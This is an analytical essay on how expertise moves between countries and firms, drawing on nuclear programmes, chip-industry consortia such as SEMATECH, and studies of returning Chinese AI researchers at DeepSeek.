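Jacques Hymans thinks this literature pays too little attention to what happens after foreign help arrives. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans 2012) starts from the surprising fact that weapons programmes slowed down even as nuclear knowledge became much easier to get. All seven states that set out to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, three have succeeded, and they took about seventeen years.

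Hymans blames bad management. Scientists work well when their government gives them resources, lets them run their own work and appeals to their national pride. Rulers who face few institutional checks tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines and frighten people, and their projects suffer. Such projects gain much less from foreign help than well-run ones do, and the help may even leave them worse off.

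Yugoslavia is his example of a weapons project that civil nuclear cooperation left worse off. The cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists contacts and opportunities in the West, and many of the best used them to leave, so other countries benefited from their training. When President Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, the people who might have built it had gone.

The same thing can happen to a secondment if the secondees do not come back. Secondees have posts waiting at home, which the Yugoslav émigrés may not have had, but they also spend several years meeting foreign employers who can see how good they are. GAO interviewed 36 foreign researchers at American national laboratories and found that they typically planned to become US citizens. Laboratory officials offered this as a reassurance, since scientists who settled in the United States would not be building a bomb elsewhere, but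 the countries that had paid for their education lost their skills.

Fuhrmann, who also reviewed Hymans's book for McAllister and colleagues' collection, was not convinced that aid drives talent away from states with weak institutions. Hymans's data included ten such states that had pursued a bomb, and Fuhrmann struggled to think of any besides Yugoslavia where this had happened. He thought that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more trained people. His best counterexample was India, which scored about the same as Yugoslavia on the book's index of government quality and had clearly benefited from civil nuclear help. Kampani added that Hymans had not shown why the Yugoslavs left, and that they might have gone for better pay.

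Hymans replied that he had never claimed foreign help always harms badly run projects, only that they tend to gain far less from it and sometimes lose. He cited Alexander Montgomery, whose statistical tests, in a book Fuhrmann had co-edited, supported Hymans's view of foreign help over Fuhrmann's. He also said that India had strong institutions in the 1960s and 1970s and that the index was too crude to rely on. He may well be right about India, but if a country with a poor score can count as well run once its project succeeds, it is hard to find a case that would prove the theory wrong.

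Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Fuhrmann includes countries that had not begun a weapons project, and aid could tempt some of them to start. Hymans deliberately studies only states that were already committed to one and asks how efficiently they worked. Both could be right if aid leads to more attempts, including more badly run ones. The slowdown Hymans describes also has a selection problem. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most rich and well-governed countries gave up the idea of a bomb, so later attempts came disproportionately from countries with weaker institutions and less industry. Kampani argues that Hymans focuses on management and gives too little weight to industrial capacity. Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still had little to show for it. Kampani blames a shortage of skilled people, weak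 industry and a chief scientist who kept his staff from talking to each other.

Know-how gained abroad would have helped with the first of these problems but less with the last, because a returnee cannot teach colleagues who are not allowed to talk to him.

### Centrifuges built with little outside help

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, doubts that foreign help is necessary. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign assistance. He and his colleagues studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that they had concluded technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s.

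Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of 20 states had acquired them without outside help. A team could consist of "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians", according to a passage that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* with a reference to Kemp's article.

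If Kemp is right, Khan's knowledge was becoming less valuable even as he used it. In 1976, Pakistan was near the start of the period in which ordinary industry became capable of making centrifuges. A Pakistani team without him might have needed several more years, but it probably would have succeeded eventually. No commercial machine replaced the skill, as happened with PCR, but better tools and published information made it easier for each country to develop.

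Kemp's cases also favour his conclusion somewhat. Several of the countries that succeeded without help, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and had excellent engineers, so their success is weak evidence about poor countries. He mostly studied programmes that existed, so he may have missed governments that looked at the problem and gave up. He measures success by a working centrifuge, but a bomb requires much more, and most of his countries never tried to build one. He also does not deny that help saves time. Jenkins notes that export controls force a country to develop the technology itself and work through the faults one by one, as Iran had to.

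Kemp and Hymans agree to a surprising extent about what remains difficult. Kemp told MIT News that states still "must know how to run a research and development program", and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that had failed at this. A scientist who has watched researchers at a good laboratory choose between approaches and deal with failures may bring home some of that ability, but can use it only if the government at home lets him manage the work.

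A country that built its centrifuges without foreign assistance may still have relied on engineers who had studied or worked abroad. Historians can trace help from a foreign government or supplier through contracts and shipments, but an engineer's years in a foreign laboratory may leave only a line on his CV, so the centrifuges he later helps build may appear entirely domestic.

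## Chip companies that lent engineers to shared laboratories

Governments often lost track of the scientists they sent to foreign laboratories. Chip companies kept better records of the engineers they seconded to laboratories shared with their rivals, because the secondments were part of a contract. These records show how many engineers went, how long they stayed and, in some cases, whether the companies sent their best people.

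Three of these ventures became well known. Five Japanese companies took part in the VLSI project, named after very-large-scale integration (putting a very large number of components on one chip). American companies worried by Japanese competition then founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which did long-term research on computers. Five years later, 14 companies joined SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. The figures below come mainly from Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), a study of the Japanese project; Bivens's *People to Watch* (1985), a newspaper article on MCC; and GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) and *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

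| | VLSI joint laboratory (1976–80) | MCC (from 1982) | SEMATECH (from 1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff from member companies | Most of about 100 researchers | About 40% of 188 researchers in 1985 | 51% of posts in the operating divisions in 1989, about 60% of technical staff in 1992 |
| Usual or planned stay | Four years | Several years | Two years |
| Joint research | Drawing finer circuits, silicon crystals, testing | Chip packaging, software, design tools, artificial intelligence | At first whole manufacturing processes, later mainly equipment |
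| What companies kept back | Chip design and other work close to products | Details of their technical problems | Their most valuable manufacturing processes |

### Japan's VLSI project

Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba did not want a joint laboratory. Politicians in the ruling party insisted on one in 1975 because they expected IBM to launch a powerful new range of computers by 1980, and the companies gave in to get government money. The companies then argued for about six months over where to put it before settling on a wing of NEC's research laboratories.

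Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory who ran the joint one, chose which researchers the companies would lend. He drew up a list of promising researchers, mostly under 40, and asked for them by name, which made it harder for a company to offer someone it could easily spare.

Tarui divided the researchers into six teams and made sure no team came entirely from one company, although most of the people under Toshiba's team leader were from Toshiba. Masato Nebashi, the retired official who managed the project, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to help them get to know each other. He also had their own companies assess their work, partly because he thought people who felt cut off from their employers would be less willing to cooperate.

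Tarui attributed some of the laboratory's success to its choice of subjects. It worked on basic problems that all five companies faced and avoided design methods close to products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The companies did the applied work in two smaller groups, whose laboratories were spread across company sites and exchanged little information. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, report that most of the project's research took place in the members' own laboratories.

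Researchers at the joint laboratory nevertheless accounted for about half of the project's more than 1,000 patent applications. The companies may have patented less of their applied work because they preferred to keep it secret. Only 16 per cent of the applications named joint inventors from different companies. Tarui saw even this as a sign of significant interaction, and the figure probably understates how much the engineers learned from each other, because they could learn a good deal without inventing anything together.

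Every researcher went back to their own company when the project ended in 1980. Tarui said that Japanese chip technology had by then caught up with IBM's. But the companies also divided the project's equipment among themselves, and by one estimate a quarter to a third of the money had gone on advanced American equipment. As in China's nuclear programme, the new machines make it hard to tell how much the returning researchers contributed.

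### The researchers MCC did not get

MCC's founders had also planned to rely on secondees. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* explains that members were supposed to lend researchers for several years, and that the researchers would then bring the results home and explain them to colleagues. But the members would not part with their best people. Bobby Inman, MCC's first head, told Bivens that "there is always a tendency to send who's available, not who's best," and that some companies had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money not to go.

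Inman rejected candidates from the member companies and hired elsewhere. In 1985 about 60 per cent of MCC's researchers, and six of its seven project directors, came from outside those companies. He later recalled hiring 90 per cent from outside, but the earlier figure is probably more reliable because he gave it at the time. The evidence that the candidates were weak comes mostly from Inman, who had to justify turning them down. Still, he would have had little reason to look elsewhere if the members had offered enough good people.

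Members also feared losing trade secrets. MCC divided its work into projects that companies paid for separately, and Inman said he would immediately send home anyone who gathered information on a project their employer had not joined. He had not yet come across such a case.

With so few people on loan, MCC had trouble getting anyone to use its results. Few people read the reports it sent out. An employee of one member company in Dallas could not get the money to visit MCC in Austin for two days. Some researchers who did visit thought the money spent on MCC should have gone to their own laboratories. Members were reluctant to describe their technical problems in detail, in case competitors heard about them. MCC wrote most of its chip-design programs in LISP, a programming language that no member adopted. An engineer on loan from a member company might have warned against it. According to Texas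 Monthly, NCR was a successful exception, a member that regularly sent scientists to look for technology it could use.

MCC had other problems besides the missing secondees. Several founding companies were cutting back as the market for large computers collapsed, and a Honeywell executive complained that MCC's staff could not tell him what they would produce by the end of the year. But a later chief executive, John McRary, thought the original plan had been right and wanted to bring in many more people on loan, as SEMATECH had done.

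### SEMATECH's secondees and Spencer's advice

SEMATECH asked its members for engineers with five to ten years' experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15 per cent of their field. To encourage companies to send such people, it promised not to hire them permanently without their employer's consent. One member considered seven applicants for each one it put forward, and wanted people who had worked at the company long enough, generally five years, to have good contacts there when they returned.

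GAO checked 20 personnel files chosen at random. Interviewers had rated ten of the engineers outstanding at least once and six no better than acceptable. The other four files contained no ratings. In 1992 executives from the member companies rated the quality of the secondees as high or very high, but they were judging people their own companies had chosen.

William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, thought attracting the best people was the most important condition for success. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, he advises companies to send their best engineers and to give them a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition when they return. Companies that didn't do this tended to lose those engineers, because competitors knew who the best people were. A secondment probably increases this risk, since the engineer spends two years working with staff from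 a dozen possible employers.

Some of the first secondees left their employers. Of the 41 engineers who had left SEMATECH by June 1989, eight had retired or resigned from the company that sent them, and twelve had completed their term and gone home. Most of the rest had been on temporary assignments or had not wanted to move to Texas.

Later secondees seem to have been happier. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 who returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all said they would go again, and 13 thought the experience had been valuable for their careers. Because GAO interviewed only people who had returned, it missed those Spencer was most worried about, who had joined a competitor instead.

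### What SEMATECH's members would not share

Spencer recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". A company could therefore send good people and still stop them from sharing what they knew.

SEMATECH originally planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes in its own factory and to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget internally. AT&T provided the process for making one memory chip and IBM the process for another, and both lent staff to help set them up. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the details on to the other members. SEMATECH's engineers showed that they could make the chip, then decided that the members would gain nothing from their getting better at it.

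In 1989 SEMATECH began to concentrate on chip makers' equipment suppliers. By 1991 about 48 per cent of its budget went on outside research, mainly contracts with suppliers, and a year later it was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason for the shift was members' reluctance to share the processes on which their success depended. GAO instead attributes it to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, threatening the suppliers' survival.

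The two explanations are compatible, because work on suppliers' machines was both urgent and easier to agree on. *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a Congressional Budget Office study, points out that such work affected competition among the suppliers but not directly among most of the members. The suppliers then began to worry that their secrets would leak to each other. SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally letting the suppliers own the resulting intellectual property.

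After this change, secondees had less chance to learn another member's manufacturing process but could still learn from that member's engineers. GAO reports that members who discussed their problems often found that they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with similar faults. In those cases, silence had protected little and had kept them from getting useful advice.

### What the members gained

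Members received one of SEMATECH's most concrete benefits largely through documents. SEMATECH built its factory in 32 weeks, while a similar one typically took two years. It gave every member the plans and specifications and held a three-day workshop, and six members intended to copy the technology in their own factories. Members also told GAO that SEMATECH had improved relations with suppliers and developed common ways of testing equipment. By the mid-1990s American companies had regained their lead in the chip market, but Spencer acknowledges that exchange rates and changes in trade barriers also helped.

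*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reviewed the research on SEMATECH's effects and found only three studies with any claim to rigour. One, by Link, Teece and Finan, calculated members' returns on a sample of completed projects. The companies had not kept consistent records of the benefits, so some of their figures were little better than guesses. The study counted as zero any benefit that a company would not put a figure on, so it probably underestimated the returns.

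John Horrigan studied how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that made both chips and computers or other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained noticeably, while those that mainly made chips, such as Intel, gained little. Companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to benefit somewhat. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's interviews at ten smaller chip makers outside SEMATECH, most of which reported slight benefits at best, though investors may have been thinking of larger companies or future gains.

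The third study, Irwin and Klenow's *High Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), examined whether SEMATECH members spent more or less on research after joining. If they spent more, SEMATECH might have been committing them to research that each would otherwise have neglected because competitors would share the benefit. If they spent less, they might have been sharing results and no longer duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow found a small fall, on the edge of statistical significance, and concluded that sharing was the better explanation. They argued that this gave the government no reason to subsidise SEMATECH.

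Flamm and Wang think this conclusion does not follow, because spending could fall under commitment as well as sharing. In the economic models, a number β between 0 and 1 measures how much one company's research helps another. If two companies spend H₁ and H₂ on research, the first benefits from H₁ + βH₂. When companies agree on their spending to maximise their joint profits, they spend more than they would separately if β is high, but less if β is low. They also note that no simple model fits SEMATECH, whose members did some research together and competed on the rest.

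SEMATECH's members paid more after the government subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before, which is perhaps the best evidence that they found it worthwhile. But neither their payments nor the three studies show how much of the value came from what the secondees brought back and how much from the reports and better equipment.

### Engineers who moved to Korea and Taiwan for good

South Korean and Taiwanese companies got know-how from leading American chip makers by hiring their engineers. Unlike secondees, these engineers had been ordinary employees of the American companies, which had no reason to treat them as a rival's staff. The American companies had not agreed to share anything with the engineers' new employers.

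Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, used patents to trace what such engineers took with them. They looked for inventors who had patented chip technology in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan, and found 78 probable matches between 1975 and 1995. Removing doubtful cases left 28 engineers, who had filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards.

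The later patents cited 572 earlier ones. For each cited patent, Song and colleagues chose a control patent that the engineer had not cited, from the same technical class and about the same date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's former employer significantly more often than the controls did, which suggests that the engineers went on building on their old company's work. They found no significant difference when they ran the same test on the region where the engineer had worked.

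The method has serious limits for judging know-how. It covers only people who patented in both places, so it misses production engineers, who may have brought the most practical skill. An engineer who cites his own old patents counts towards the result, even if he learned nothing else from his colleagues. Patents are public, so a Korean company could have read and cited them without hiring anyone. The controls show that the engineers favoured their old employer's patents, but not how much time the engineers saved their new employers.

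Interviews and company records suggest that hiring experienced engineers saved Samsung time. Samsung licensed memory chip designs from Micron, an American start-up that needed the money, but Micron was very reluctant to reveal the know-how behind them. In 1983 Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers from American companies, many of them Korean. The laboratory helped Samsung master its first memory chip within six months, although competitors had predicted more than three years. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked abroad and another 14 had graduate degrees from American universities. Samsung also had plenty of absorptive capacity, as it spent 12.6 per cent of its sales on research in 1987. Manufacturers eager to prove their newest equipment gave it full technical support.

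When Hyundai tried to hire two important Samsung engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the president of South Korea to step in, and both engineers went back to Samsung.

### The rules for rivals and the exclusion of foreigners

Companies with this much to lose still lent engineers to shared laboratories, partly because the rules gave them some control over who would benefit. SEMATECH's members promised to support it for four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A company's payments largely decided how many engineers it could send, so in 1989 the number ranged from three to 27. This eased the problem of relative gains, since members with more people learning at SEMATECH were usually paying more. MCC gave the companies that had paid for a project exclusive rights to its results for three years. In Japan, the two groups of companies took turns providing the chairman, while a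 government engineer ran the joint laboratory.

IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC, apparently because they had little to learn from the other members. Both later joined SEMATECH. Three companies left SEMATECH in 1992.

The VLSI project admitted no foreign companies, and it even left out some important Japanese ones, including Sony, Sharp and Matsushita. After American chip makers complained of unfair competition, the Japanese government announced in January 1980 that they could license the project's patents. The licences gave them access to the project's explicit knowledge but not to the experience of its 100 researchers. SEMATECH was equally strict about foreign companies. Flamm and Wang report that it turned away NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

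SEMATECH excluded foreign companies, but its members still worked with them elsewhere. By 1992 IBM was developing a new memory chip with Toshiba and Siemens, and another member, Advanced Micro Devices, had a joint project with Fujitsu. Engineers could therefore take some of what they had learned at SEMATECH into these partnerships.

SEMATECH relaxed its policy when the next step became too expensive. In the mid-1990s chip makers wanted to move to larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make chips. Ham and colleagues estimated that developing the tools would cost more than $10 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for the previous wafer size. In 1995 SEMATECH set up an international project with companies from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, and secondees filled about 90 per cent of its technical posts. The project mostly tested suppliers' machines, so members could take part without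 revealing much about their own processes. The following year, ten Japanese companies formed a separate consortium, Selete. Samsung joined the American-led project and, according to the National Academies, also became a client of Selete.

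## Chinese AI researchers in the United States, and the staff of DeepSeek

SEMATECH knew which company had lent it each engineer and roughly when that engineer would go home. Nobody keeps a similar list of the Chinese AI researchers who have studied or worked in the United States. Most were students or ordinary employees, not secondees. They were free to stay, and usually no employer in China was holding a job for them. But some went home to work for companies that compete with American ones, so their careers offer some evidence about what AI researchers take with them.

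DeepSeek, which started in 2023, is the best-known of these companies. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that did about as well as a leading OpenAI model on reasoning tasks. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17 per cent in a day. Americans had assumed they were well ahead, and some wondered whether their universities had trained the people who built R1.

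### Rebuilding a career from published papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, took the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers and searched for each one in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that lists the institutions researchers gave on their other papers. They put these institutions in date order to trace career paths, such as from China to the United States and back, and counted the most recent institution as the person's present workplace. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

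The method captures only what people published. It may miss an engineer who spent three years on secret models at an American company, and it may count a student's two-year visit as one year if the student published only once. Career paths also don't show what people learned abroad or whether DeepSeek used it. Of the 197 people credited on the paper for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, 47 worked in data annotation or in business and compliance rather than research.

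OpenAlex also confuses people who share a name, which is common with Chinese names in Roman letters. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested it on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that it often credited them with other people's papers. Among the Chinese scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. The publication year was also wrong for 162 of the 463 papers they examined, a serious problem for anyone using those dates to calculate time spent abroad. Zhao and Chen used AI agents to identify who wrote what, so their own benchmark probably contains some mistakes. But OpenAlex's users also knew about the problem. In a user forum thread titled *Significant errors in author information*, one person told a team that depended on author records that it was "right not to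 trust the data".

Zegart and Johnston seem to have credited some of DeepSeek's staff with other people's careers in this way. They report that Zhenda Xie, a member of DeepSeek's core team, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American scientific society. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched for people's biographies online and found that Xie had studied only in China. Zegart and Johnston also describe Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, while Allen reports that he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. Both men could have worked in America after studying in China, but mistaken identity is more likely. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, which would be unusual backgrounds for people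 who develop language models.

Allen's approach avoids most of these mix-ups but covers far fewer people. He searched for the educational backgrounds of 31 DeepSeek researchers, mainly those listed as core contributors in its papers, and found them for 22. He counted degrees, so his totals leave out one person who had been a visiting student at Stanford.

### DeepSeek's authors in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution that added two papers, for the models V3.2 and V4. They used a stricter rule for whom to include, but the number of authors still grew by more than half.

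| | 2025 edition | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart conclude that their earlier findings still hold and that most have become clearer. More than half of DeepSeek's authors have never had an affiliation outside China, and 70.3 per cent of those who moved between countries ended up in China. (Those who moved must be a different group from the 126 authors with a foreign affiliation and from the 80 with an American one, because 70.3 per cent of either group does not correspond to a whole number of people.) But over a year the share with American experience rose from about 24 to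 30 per cent, and the share who had only ever worked or studied in China fell slightly.

Most of the 13 people who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned to China, and length of stay did not predict who returned. Thirteen people are too few to conclude much about long stays. In the 2025 edition, 31 of the 49 people with American affiliations appeared to have been in the country for only one year.

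Comparing the two editions also reveals a problem with the records. Both describe a "Key Team" of 31 people who had worked on all the papers covered, five in the 2025 edition and seven in the 2026 update. Anyone who worked on all seven must have worked on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. But 14 of them had purely Chinese careers in the 2025 edition, and only ten did in the update. Unless four of them took foreign posts during the year, OpenAlex's records of their earlier careers must have changed. Zegart and Johnston also originally published the team's median citation count as 501, but the update gives that earlier median as about 700.

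The same errors may affect the finding that the 80 people with American affiliations are the most accomplished in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations. When OpenAlex merges two people's records, the combined profile has more papers, more citations and usually more workplaces than either person had. This would make people with foreign affiliations look more distinguished even if they were not. Many of the citations are also to DeepSeek's own recent papers, so they do not show how good people were when they joined.

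The finding that DeepSeek hired mostly from Chinese institutions is more reliable, because Allen reached it in a different way. Merged profiles tend to credit people with foreign careers they never had, which would make the home-grown share look too small. Unpublished work abroad would have the opposite effect, but probably for fewer people.

### Why ten per cent and 70 per cent can both be right

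*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published six months before the update, seems at first to contradict it. The study uses a sample of 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

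One study started with Chinese researchers in the United States, and the other started with DeepSeek's staff. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them go home. A Chinese company hires 40 of the 100, and its papers also credit ten people who are still in America. Anyone who follows the 1,000 will find that 10 per cent returned. Anyone who starts with the company's papers will find that 40 of the 50 authors with American experience, or 80 per cent, are in China. If 500 people had gone home and the company had still hired 40 of them, the second figure would still be 80 per cent. One therefore cannot work out from a company's staff how many people returned overall.

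The figures for DeepSeek and for Chinese researchers abroad are compatible. If about 70 per cent of DeepSeek's 80 authors with American affiliations are in China, that is 56 people. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). Their percentages imply that about 1,800 of these people had a first degree from China and worked in another country, usually the United States. If one in ten of them went home, China would gain about 180 people, more than three times as many as DeepSeek seems to have. The full pool is larger, because the sample covers only 40 per cent of the authors at one conference.

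Only 70 per cent of DeepSeek's authors have addresses in China, which is surprisingly low for a Chinese company. Some of the others may have left DeepSeek or worked with it from abroad, and some may have been confused with a namesake in another country.

The two studies also covered different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers already at American institutions and publishing at a top conference. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors. Many of DeepSeek's authors had apparently made only a short visit. A visiting student who keeps a place at a Chinese university is expected back, so these short visits were closer to secondments than most careers in either study.

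Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten returnees in 100 is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed for the long term. The sample is small, so the true share returning to China could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per cent, assuming the 100 were chosen at random. The number of returnees is also a poor guide to their importance. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities, where they can teach far more people than they could in most companies.

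### Did more people return in 2026?

Several news organisations reported during 2026 that more Chinese researchers were going home. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers doing so. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) put the number leaving in the thousands across all fields. The reasons it gave included uncertain funding and suspicion of China in the United States, and larger research budgets at home. It reported that the trend had been accelerating since the 2010s.

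The Financial Times asked in July why America was losing its Chinese AI stars. The article, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *لماذا تخسر أمريكا نجوم الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينيين؟* (Wu, 2026), begins with Yang Zhilin, who received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and later founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yang's case shows what the United States can lose, but it is a poor example of a new wave of departures because Sheehan and Zhuang had already counted him among their ten returnees.

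A doctoral student in Texas estimated in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them were going back to China, three times the share in Sheehan and Zhuang's study. This is one person's impression of one circle, but students who finish their degrees now may well be more willing to leave than people who had settled in America by 2019. They have had less time to settle, and Chinese companies can offer them work that did not exist in China a few years ago.

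Ma and Yang's study is the most useful check on these reports, although its data end with the 2025 conference. In 2022, 27 per cent of authors worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States. By 2025, China had overtaken the United States, with 41 per cent against 34 per cent. Among authors with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from 57 to 69 per cent over the same period.

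This increase could have happened without anyone returning. If 57 of 100 such authors work in China, adding 39 new ones who have never left China brings the share there to 96 of 139, or 69 per cent. Ma and Yang think something like this is the main reason. Chinese graduates can find good AI jobs at home more easily than before, and it has become harder for them to get American visas.

On Ma and Yang's count, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every American-trained researcher working in China there were 30 Chinese-trained ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Chinese policy may narrow the gap further. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the government has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants but has had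 trouble attracting foreigners.

So the reports of a rise in 2026 are plausible, but no good count confirms them yet. Fewer students going to America would also matter in the long run, because people who never go cannot bring anything back. Li, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, made this point in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li expected famous scientists and founders to keep crossing borders, but students and mid-career engineers to do so less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. China has begun to restrict foreign travel by some AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up*.

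### What the returnees may have added

According to Johnston and Zegart, most of DeepSeek's authors with American experience have taken both research methods and credentials back to China. Their data are reasonable evidence about credentials but include no direct evidence about methods.

Some people with American experience do seem to have held important positions. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had been at American institutions. Two of them, affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan, were among the four core contributors to DeepSeek's coding model of June 2024 and later among the 18 for R1. Yet Allen found that every R1 core contributor he could trace had taken all their degrees in China. Both findings can be true if these people went to America as visiting students. Such visits may also be consistent with Liang's remark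 that nobody on the V2 model's team had come back from overseas, since he may not have counted a visit as living abroad.

Very few of the visits were to companies that build frontier AI. Most of the 65 American institutions in the 2025 edition are universities, and Google is the only developer of frontier models among them. The returnees therefore probably learned how to do good academic research, as Chinese physicists had at Dubna, rather than how an American company trains its largest models. There may be exceptions that left no publications. Allen found one DeepSeek researcher with an Australian doctorate who had apparently been an intern at Nvidia. Xie had been an intern at Microsoft's research laboratory for Asia, which has offices in China, so someone can learn from an American company there without leaving the country.

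Chinese universities taught most of the staff whose education is known. In Allen's sample, nine people had graduate degrees from Peking University and four from Tsinghua. Allen identified 13 of their advisers. Eight had taken all their degrees in China and only three had American doctorates, although he had expected to find that the advisers had trained in the West. American training may have reached DeepSeek through these three or through earlier generations of teachers, but a good student no longer needed to train in the United States.

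DeepSeek's staff could also learn from published research, just as American developers could learn from work done in China. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft in Beijing, for example, developed and published a method for training very deep neural networks. Papers alone were not enough for the builders of TEA lasers, but AI researchers often publish their code and sometimes a whole trained model, which leaves less for a visitor to discover. They are less likely to publish failed experiments or the reasons why a large training run went wrong. A returnee who had worked on such runs could save a laboratory time by sharing that knowledge.

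DeepSeek's own projects gave its staff plenty of practice. They published a paper on an early language model in January 2024, one on V2 in May and one on V3 in December. V2 introduced a design that cost 42.5 per cent less to train than the company's earlier model, and V3 used the same basic design on a larger scale. By then the team could train a very large model without ever having to restart from an earlier stage. People acquire this kind of skill by doing the work repeatedly, and the same 31 people took part throughout. Some may have learned faster because of what they had seen in America, but nobody has shown that they did.

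They also needed a great deal of computing power. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, enough to run 2,000 chips continuously for nearly two months. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $6 million. Zegart and Johnston cite outside experts who thought the company's real spending on computing was closer to half a billion dollars. A returnee cannot bring home thousands of chips, but one who knows how to use them efficiently can do more with a limited supply.

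A laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without hiring anyone who built it. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning skills to six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A company can do much the same with a rival's model if it can get enough of that model's answers. This makes it harder to credit returnees when a Chinese model catches up with an American one. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps less when a laboratory is trying to get ahead.

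About half of DeepSeek's authors had never left China, but the others may still have been important. The company might also have hired people with American experience because they were already excellent, and they might have done just as well without going. None of these talent studies measures what a returnee added to a laboratory's output. That would require comparing similar laboratories with and without returnees, or one laboratory before and after they arrived. Giorcelli and Li could make such a comparison for Chinese steel plants because fires and delays had largely decided which plants missed their training. AI companies, however, choose their staff, and those with the most money can usually afford both the best returnees and the most chips.

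The United States also benefited from the Chinese researchers who went there, and most of them are still there. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of an article by Ma. Sheehan told KrASIA that nobody could know how many researchers were engaged in economic espionage, but stressed how much Chinese researchers had contributed in America. Keeping them all out would stop some know-how from reaching China, but the United States would lose the larger number who stay.

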